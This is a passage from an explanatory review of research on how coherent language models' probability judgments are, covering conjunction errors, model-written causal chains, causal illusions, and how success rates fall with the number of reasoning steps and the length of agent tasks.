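| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

The rule for "A and B" rules out the conjunction fallacy. Of the six rules, o1-mini broke this one least often, partly because it allows a wide range of answers. If A has a probability of 0.5 and B has 0.6, any probability from 0.1 to 0.5 for both together satisfies the rule. The conditional rules allow only one answer. The rule with three events is the chain rule for a short causal chain, and o1-mini broke it in about a third to a half of cases.

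The results for reworded questions suggest that much of this was instability. A model whose answers change substantially when a question is reworded will give probabilities that violate almost any equation, even if it has learned the rule.

Newer models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, the last rule in the table, which splits an event into the different circumstances in which it could happen. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. By the correct calculation, one of them, the *Gazette*, has a 0.258 chance of being a careful paper. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

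0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For both models, the difference was no more than about half a point on half of the items.

All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the item stated every number and involved a single claim. They did worst when the item described reliability only in words, such as "usually", and the event required several linked claims to be true. Stories from an AI advisor usually have both of these features. On items with both, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, was equivalent to answering 69% when its other answers implied 50%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was equivalent to answering 54%.

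The models did not all overrate combinations. Haiku's direct answers were generally higher than its other answers implied, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash were lower. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question and found that the wording that prompted more reasoning made the answers neither more nor less coherent.

### Linda and the language models

The earliest conjunction tests gave models the problems that psychologists had given to people. Binz and Schulz's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 made the same mistake about Linda that people usually make. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), by Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT judged in 18 of 20 trials that a woman was more likely to be an artist who likes to read than to be an artist, while people did so in 10 of 20.

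By 2024, researchers had begun asking models for numerical probabilities as well as choices. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews this work. Zhu and Griffiths found that models' probabilities broke several rules of probability, but that larger models broke them by smaller amounts. Chadimová and colleagues found that models made fewer conjunction errors when meaningless codes replaced the words that trigger the error. This suggests the models had been responding to a familiar association, much as Tversky and Kahneman thought people do.

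Better models seemed to make these errors less often. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to 2024 on ten classic questions about beliefs, including a conjunction problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, and its predecessor to only two. According to Jhang's review, a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's.

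Jev's results cast doubt on some of this progress. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the standard problem 500 times, and it was right every time. They then edited the problem but kept its structure. One option was still an occupation, and the other was still that occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

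These are 500 repetitions of one question, so the contrast could reflect a peculiarity of one edited text. The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 answers. It got eleven scenarios right every time and nine wrong every time. In two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the options was reversed.

### Memorised problems

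An obvious explanation is that Jev had seen the Linda problem before, since many textbooks and articles include it along with the correct answer. A model trained on such text could learn that answer without learning to apply the rule to other problems.

Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results don't establish this. A model that relied only on memory wouldn't be expected to get eleven new scenarios right every time. The scenarios also varied in subject, language, grammar and the plausibility of the added detail, and any of these might explain why some were harder. The effect of the order of the options suggests another factor, since memorising the Linda problem wouldn't make a model prefer an option because of its position.

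Other evidence makes it more plausible that memorisation is part of the explanation. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises but only 59% on those with counterintuitive answers. They also did more than 20% worse on disguised versions of well-known problems than on the originals. A model that worked out the answers should have done about equally well on both.

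Success on a famous problem is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar one. No textbook contains the story of the drought, the rival bakery and the second oven, so an advisor has to apply the rule on its own.

Jev is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot that reasons before it answers. Jhang wrote new problems and tried them on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One problem describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends in the hills with a camera, recording the birds he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck *and* belongs to a birdwatching club. A model that judged only how well the description fits might have given far more weight to the birdwatching club.

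Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely part, such as driving a truck, from the probability of the combination. This difference should never be above zero. On average, it was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the models answered in separate conversations than when they gave all the probabilities together. The difference can rise and still be negative, so this doesn't mean the models usually committed the fallacy. The average for Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher reasoning setting was below zero even in separate conversations. Jhang doesn't report how often individual answers broke the rule, so the results can't be compared directly with Jev's 54%.

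### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. An advisor that overstates every probability in the bakery story but multiplies them correctly is also coherent, so the owner would find no contradiction in its figures. A model can more easily make its numbers agree when it gives them all in one conversation, because it can fit its later answers to its earlier ones.

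More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score (correlation 0.91). Paleka and colleagues found the strongest link for the rule that P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Models that came closer to satisfying this rule had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge test were less closely correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

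Some rules were nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass that check by answering 50% to everything. Those answers would fail the conditional check, because the probability of both events happening should then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5. Even the strong correlations come from a small group of models, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

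If incoherence caused the errors, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts followed the rule the program enforced more closely, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. When two answers disagree, the rules of probability don't show which to change.

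Potash's results are similar. Within each model, the answers that clashed most with the model's other answers had roughly two to five times the error of the coherent ones. Some of this is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the answer built up from the separate parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about statistical models that choose which data to collect next, calling incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". Incoherence could change a model's choice, but how much the change hurt the results depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

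For the best current models, the warning is usually faint. An error of 1.5 percentage points hardly matters when the true probability is 40%, but adding 1.5 points to the bakery path's 1.8% would nearly double it. Potash included only events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, so his items can't show whether errors stay that large for such unlikely events. If the error shrinks in proportion to the odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap would raise 1.8% only to about 1.9%.

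The events in these studies are also much shorter than the stories an advisor might tell. Andrews and Sarkar's longest joint events cover four trading days, Paleka and colleagues' conditional chains have three events, and Potash's combined claims have two to five parts. In each study, the researchers or a program they used chose the events and spelled out how they were related. An advisor that writes a ten-step story chooses the steps itself and may leave the relations between them vague.

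## The causal chains that models write

A model that generates the steps of a story itself may also include causal links that don't exist. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Liesbeth Allein and colleagues had nine models write causal chains and then tested the links.

The researchers started with 276 cause-and-effect pairs, such as CO2 emissions and ocean acidification, that people had connected in arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. They gave each pair to nine models and asked for every possible chain of events between the two. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

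The paper reports a total of 16,230 chains with 83,688 links, or about five links per chain. (Its counts for the individual models add up to 17,095 chains and 87,355 links. The stated totals seem to omit o1's output for the Reddit pairs, which exactly matches the difference.) For the pairs from X, Mistral Nemo averaged about four chains per pair and Llama 3.1 Nemotron more than twenty. One chain by Phi 4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had 523 links. Even if each link had a probability of 99%, the whole chain would have a probability of about 0.5%.

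### Models questioned about their own links

Allein and colleagues then split the chains into single links and asked each model about its own links in the form "Does X cause Y?" The models answered yes to most. But when the researchers swapped the two events, the models still answered yes about half the time.

Some of those answers are reasonable. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight and melt more ice. Air pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees lets soil and pollutants wash into rivers. The climate has many such loops, so the true error rate is probably below half.

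The models sometimes answered "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" differently, which is harder to excuse because the two questions mean the same thing. On two measures of disagreement that run from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in the original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) used six published causal graphs (diagrams of which variables directly cause which) as a firmer standard for right and wrong. The graphs came from fields such as medicine and ecology. They asked 12 models about each ordered pair of variables and counted how often a model wrongly accepted a direct link.

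| Relation in the published graph | Wrongly accepted as a direct cause |
|---|---|
| Indirect (exposure to a virus causes a positive test, but only through infection) | 40.0% |
| Reversed | 36.0% |
| No direct link of any other kind | 28.2% |

The rate of wrong yes answers was only about eight points higher for reversed real links than for the remaining pairs. Much of the models' trouble with direction may therefore be a general tendency to answer yes. Allein and colleagues did not include unrelated pairs, so their results can't separate this tendency from a specific difficulty with direction.

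The models were also usually confident when they accepted a reversed link, giving a confidence of at least 80% in 84.6% of cases. Larger models did better on five of the six graphs, but not on the biggest, where on average fewer than 2% of the links that models accepted were in the published version. All 12 models have openly available weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

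Allein and colleagues expected longer chains to contain a smaller share of links that the models would accept. This was true of some models, but for others the share rose with length. Even then, a long chain can still be less reliable than a short one, because the share describes the average link and a longer chain has more links that can fail.

### What human readers thought

Ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty judged 36 of o1's chains without knowing that a model had written them. Four of them assessed each chain, deciding whether every link was causal and whether the chain was coherent, meaning that each step followed naturally from the one before. By majority vote, every link was causal in 27 chains, and 24 chains were coherent.

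The students hardly agreed with one another, though. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa compares observed agreement, which is how often two judges of the same chain give the same answer, with the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the students answered yes 75% of the time, two students answering at random at that rate would agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. On this assumption, the kappa of 0.084 for causal links means that they agreed in about 66% of cases, and the kappa of 0.035 for coherence means about 64%.

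Kappa can be low even when judges usually agree, because chance agreement is already close to 100% if nearly everyone says yes to everything. But here the low kappa undermines the majority votes. If every student had said yes to three quarters of the chains at random, about 27 of the 36 chains would still have received at least three yeses out of four.

For each of 18 pairs of cause and effect, Allein and colleagues chose one chain that the models had largely accepted and one that they had largely rejected, so the 27 out of 36 is not a pass rate for o1's ordinary output. The students' verdicts differed from the models' on half of the chains, as we would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated.

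In one case, nearly all the models rejected a chain that all four students accepted:

climate change → ocean acidification → death of shell-forming organisms → disruption of marine food webs → collapse of fish populations → species at risk of extinction

The scoring may explain this. To pass a chain, a model had to answer yes to every link and no to every reversed link. But a collapse of fish populations also disrupts marine food webs, so a model that sensibly answered yes to that reversed link would have failed the chain.

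### Why a yes is not a probability

Even if models and readers had agreed on every link, their answers would not show how likely the chains were. For example, the question "Does ocean acidification cause the death of shell-forming organisms?" is about general causation, so the answer is yes even if most of the organisms survive.

A chain in which every link gets a yes can therefore have almost any probability. If each of four links has a conditional probability of 0.9, the chain is completed 66% of the time once it has started. If each has a conditional probability of 0.09, it is completed about one time in 15,000. Both chains pass the yes-or-no test at every link. The test also misses threshold effects.

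Asking for the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the confidence that Kumar and colleagues collected is about whether a link exists. Someone can be 99% sure that smoking causes lung cancer and still put a particular smoker's risk at one in seven. If the owner multiplied the confidences for each link in the bakery story, she would get a rough probability that all the links are real, not that the events will happen.

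### The order of telling and the pull of memory

An AI advisor also has to read causal stories, because people describe their circumstances before asking what to do. Models have made two kinds of mistake when reading these stories, one from the order of the words and one from what the models learned in training.

Older language models could mistake the order in which a text named two events for cause and effect. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, trained Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on sentences about numbered events, such as "event1 preceded event2". The events were invented so that the model couldn't rely on remembered answers. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, the model identified the correct cause 93% of the time if the test statement also named the cause first ("event1 causes event2"). If the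 statement named the cause second ("event2 is caused by event1"), it did so only 2% of the time.

Reversing the word order in just 10% of the training sentences weakened this habit. But the model then made another error, the post hoc fallacy, in which it took "came before" to mean "caused". The larger versions of Llama 2 made this error more often than the smaller ones. Joshi and colleagues reduced it with further training that included statements about which events did and did not cause others.

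Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, found a similar weakness when models with no special training read ordinary stories. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model on stories that told a causal chain either in order or backwards. In one backward story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which someone had organised as a result of an art exhibition. The wording makes the causes explicit, and researchers who had not seen the original chains recovered the right order in 98% of a sample of 100 stories.

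GPT-4o did very well when the story followed the causal order. It did worse when the story told the events in reverse, and its accuracy fell further as the number of events grew. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

Models' prior knowledge also caused problems. Yamin and colleagues built stories from a database of causal claims and separated the questions by whether the story agreed with that knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of the answers.

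| Story | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Read from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written sentences, as expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences, against expectation | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, as expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, against expectation | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first wrote out the whole causal graph of the story, and the researchers took the answer from that graph. This removed most of the errors, and it also worked for stories told backwards. When they gave the model both its graph and the backward story and asked again, the improvement disappeared. The model could evidently extract the right structure, but did not use it when it also had the story.

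For example, suppose the bakery owner mentions that her rival buys flour from a local mill at a fixed price. The advisor then has to set aside its general knowledge that expensive flour hurts bakeries, but a model that relies on memory will keep that link in its story.

Some of the answers that Yamin and colleagues marked wrong are defensible. They scored answers as if causation were transitive, so if a chain leads from the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices, the erosion must count as a cause of the higher prices. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive, and people often deny that the first event in a chain caused the last even when they accept every link. This objection doesn't explain why order mattered, because GPT-4o gave the expected answers when the stories told events in the order they happened.

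### Seeing causes that are not there

Psychologists call it a causal illusion when someone sees a causal connection without evidence for one. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* measured the strength of this illusion in models using 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 imaginary patients. In a typical set, the recovery rate was 40% both for patients who took a pill and for those who didn't. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). The researchers counted only 0 as correct.

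| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

A rating above 0 was not always a mistake. Some scenarios named real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and paracetamol's known effectiveness could justify a higher rating whatever happened to the invented patients. The models may also avoid the ends of a scale. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 100, which may have discouraged zeros if the instructions used the same wording. However, ratings were no lower for made-up drugs and diseases, where the models had only the patient data to use. GPT-4o-Mini's average of 76 is also much too high to be explained by avoiding 0.

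No people took part in that experiment. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* compared models with people, found the models worse, and suggests a reason. In two of its three tasks, most models preferred the option with more positive statements about it, as if the number of statements were evidence of quality. When given ambiguous stories, the models tended to connect events that were close together in time or looked socially suspicious. The researchers reduced such inferences in one open-source model by adjusting its internal features.

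Asking for practical advice may make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six scenarios about organisations adopting AI. In each scenario two things were correlated, but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models were given each scenario once as an academic question and once as a practical one. They were less cautious about causation in their practical answers, though the caution could recover when they were asked to correct those answers. Six scenarios on one subject are a narrow basis for a general claim, but a bakery owner's question about an oven is much closer to the practical version.

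### Where models do better than people

Models compare well with people at reasoning from causes they are given. Suppose the rival bakery might close because flour is expensive or because it has lost its lease, and the two causes are unrelated. If the bakery closes and the owner then learns that it lost its lease, she has less reason to suspect the price of flour. This inference is called explaining away, and people do too little of it. They also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, even when they know the two are independent.

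*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students on questions of this kind. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, both older models, did the opposite and treated one cause as evidence for the other.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Learning about one cause lowered the students' estimate of the other by only about 10 points out of 100, while most models lowered theirs by much more. Most models also treated independent causes as independent. Irrelevant sentences in the question made many models less reliable, though reasoning step by step largely restored their performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any condition.

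The students, however, left more room for causes that nobody had mentioned. Dettki and colleagues measured this by fitting a formula to each set of answers. For an effect with one of its stated causes present, it reduces to

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)

Here m is the strength of the stated cause, and b is the chance that something unmentioned causes the effect. Fitting m and b to the answers gave a higher m and a lower b for most models than for the students.

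This could matter a good deal in a long chain. In an invented example, one reasoner uses m = 0.9 and b = 0.05, and another uses m = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The first gives each link a probability of 90.5% and the second gives it 72%, so over five links they put the path at 61% and 19%. The first also thinks the effect rarely happens without its stated cause (5%, against 30% for the second), and so underrates other routes to the outcome. Dettki and colleagues did not test chains. They also did not specify in their questions whether unmentioned causes should count, so the models' literal reading is fair.

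These results are compatible with the causal illusions. In Dettki's experiments, the students and models learned from the question what caused what. In the health scenarios, the models had to decide whether there was a cause, and they did that badly. An AI advisor writing a story first chooses the causes, then reasons from them as if someone had supplied them.

### The probability of a model's own story

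None of these experiments asked a model how likely its own story was. A brief search found no studies that do this systematically, with probabilities for many multi-step stories.

Some work comes close. To build their *Com²* benchmark, Xiong and colleagues had a model write two chains to the same final event, one likelier than the other, but did not ask for numerical probabilities. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a forecasting system that scores causal chains and calculates a probability from them, but that probability is for the answer to a forecasting question, not for a story that a model has told a user.

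Haghighat and Janzing (2026) asked a model for the probabilities of the links in its own causal chain, but report only one worked example in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary American became homeless long-term, and told it that each event should be a likely consequence of the ones leading to it. Claude wrote about a man with schizophrenia who can't always get his medication. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked Claude how likely each event was to result in the next.

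| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| Illness → fired from three jobs | 0.55 |
| Fired → savings gone and apartment lost | 0.80 |
| Apartment lost → no family support | 0.05 |
| No family support → long-term homelessness | 0.20 |

The product is 0.0044. Claude had instructions to make every step likely, but by its own estimates the path has less than a 1 in 200 chance, even for a man who already has the illness.

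The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. Losing an apartment doesn't cause a man's parents to die or his sister to stop speaking to him. Claude included these links in its diagram but not in its list of causal links, and Haghighat and Janzing deliberately used the diagram because it made an instructive case. Their question about family support also left out the man's schizophrenia, although in the story a psychotic episode drove his sister away. The chain rule requires a probability that takes the illness into account, which would probably be higher than 0.05.

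Haghighat and Janzing also compare the path with the outcome, using what they call a pathway explanation score:

score = 1 − log P(rest of the path, given the first event) / log P(outcome)

The score is 1 if the first event makes everything after it certain, and 0 if the rest of the path, given the first event, is only as likely as the outcome was to begin with. If 0.05% of the population is homeless long-term, Claude's story scores 0.29. Claude put the rate at about 0.2% in another answer, which lowers the score to 0.13.

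They also prove that strong links don't guarantee a strong chain. Suppose a meteorite has a one in 100 million chance of landing in the owner's town this month, and a 1% chance of hitting the rival bakery if it does. The landing makes a hit 100 million times more likely, and a hit would certainly close the bakery, so both links look strong. But if the rival already has a 1% chance of closing this month for ordinary reasons, the landing raises that only to about 2%, and the score for the whole path is roughly zero.

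## How reliability changes with the number of reasoning steps

By Claude's own estimates, its story about the homeless man had less than a 1 in 200 chance, and Claude could have calculated that figure correctly. An unlikely story and faulty reasoning are separate problems, although both get worse with length according to a similar formula.

Suppose the advisor needs 20 steps of reasoning to work out that the bakery story has a 1.8% chance, and gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it makes no mistakes is about 82%. The owner shouldn't multiply this by the 1.8%, because a mistake in the reasoning doesn't make a drought any less likely.

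### Success after n steps

Let p be the probability that a model gets a step right when it has got all the earlier ones right. By the chain rule, the probability of n correct steps is the product of n such numbers. If p is the same every time, the product is simply

P(no mistake in n steps) = p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

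n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% per step, success falls to half after 0.693 / 0.01005 = 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps.

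The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the whole task, and that the accuracy of each step doesn't depend on earlier steps. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 138. Mistakes may also be concentrated in a few problems. A model that solved 99 problems out of 100 flawlessly and got every step of the hundredth wrong would also average 99% per step, but it would succeed 99% of the time however long the problems were.

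### Early tests and a limit on single answers

Researchers were testing models on chains of inference before chatbots became popular. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) describes two early benchmarks. RuleTaker gave a model facts and rules in ordinary language and asked questions that took different numbers of inference steps to answer, and ProofWriter extended this to writing proofs. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as problems combined more parts, according to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). The same year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the formula to tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes one at a time. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recounts, a 1% error rate per token would leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct, and almost no much longer ones.

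A multi-hop question needs several facts joined in order. To give the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of a certain novel, a model must first find the author, then the film, then the actor. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, looked for a ceiling on accuracy when a model has to do all of this in one response. They compare β, the uncertainty about the answer that the response must remove, with C, the most information the response can carry. Both are in bits. If all the possible answers are equally likely and β is greater than C + 1, then

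accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β

With about 1,000 possible answers, β, the information needed to identify the right one, is 10 bits. A response that could carry only 4 bits would be right at most half the time. Wan and colleagues assume that β rises with the length of the text and exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. Under that assumption, the highest possible accuracy stays at 100% for easy questions and drops steeply once a question needs too many steps.

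The theorem defines β as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we have the question and the text. If the text determines the answer, as it does for a well-posed question, β is zero and the theorem sets no limit. The steep drop therefore depends on the added assumption about hops. Wan and colleagues report that the accuracy of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, followed the predicted curves on artificial questions.

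The proposed remedy may be useful even if the theorem doesn't explain why it works. A program asks the model for one fact at a time, inserts each answer into the remaining question, and discards the earlier reasoning. This did better than asking for everything at once.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate the third cause. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and had no decisions to make.

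All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, whereas the simple formula holds it constant.

The growing length of the conversation might have been reducing the models' accuracy, or their earlier mistakes might have been leading to more. To separate these two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and increasing model size did not fix this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model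 learns in training to continue a text in the likeliest way, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 models stayed equally accurate with their reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models handle far more additions in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

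| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without any written reasoning, even very large models managed six at most. Applying the simple formula to GPT-5's result gives about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 additions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and several stronger models have followed.

Mittal found that nine models, most of them older, could complete far fewer steps reliably. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each point to learn where the next one was.

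| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Across all four kinds of task, a pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But under that formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B's rate should have fallen from 87% to about 75%. It fell to 13%. Mittal's other measurements also suggest that p falls as an attempt goes on. In long attempts, the average accuracy of a step dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and a model that had gone wrong rarely recovered. The percentages in the table look like fifteenths, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts.

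Errors don't have to grow with each step, however. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much of an error in one step reaches the next. An error of 0.01 grows to 0.58 after ten steps if each step multiplies it by 1.5, but almost disappears if each step halves it. The paper proves that a small model trained to improve an estimate step by step can learn to shrink its errors, so that more steps bring it closer to the truth. In three small language models trained on graph problems, errors grew quickly over as few as six steps. Training that reduced the multiplying factor raised accuracy by 3.5% on average.

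### The half-life of an AI agent

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

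P(success) = (1/2)^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the half-life. The formula has the same form as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it would be expected to succeed at about a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Ord's formula also predicts how short tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. For an 80% success rate, tasks should be about a third as long as the half-life, and for 99%, about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 15 minutes. The formula fitted other agents less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the data, reports that the 80% horizons (the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time) were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons,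 rather than the third that the formula predicts.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t / T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. With k around 0.6, agents would do better on very long tasks than Ord had thought, but worse on short ones. An agent with a 59-minute horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 3 seconds, instead of the 51 seconds given by the half-life formula. Ord added that METR's type of curve fits the data about equally well and puts the 99% horizon some 20 times higher, so he considers any figure for such high reliability deeply uncertain.

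A falling risk could mean that agents settle into a task and recover from early mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It would succeed at 41% of 40-minute tasks and 29% of 80-minute tasks. A constant risk would predict 17% for the longer tasks, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although its risk of failure never changes within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves alone can never rule it out, however much data go into them.

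Running the same task more than once can test whether the risk is constant within each task. If it is, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a 40-minute task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at an 80-minute task (29% of the time in the example). If the agent succeeds in both 40-minute attempts more often than in the single 80-minute attempt, its risk is rising within tasks.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no model for which the risk was clearly falling. In the older of two data sets, the risk seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer set, this result was much less stable, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the risk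 would seem to rise even if mistakes never built up.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

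Even so, the horizons have kept growing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly a year earlier. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long.

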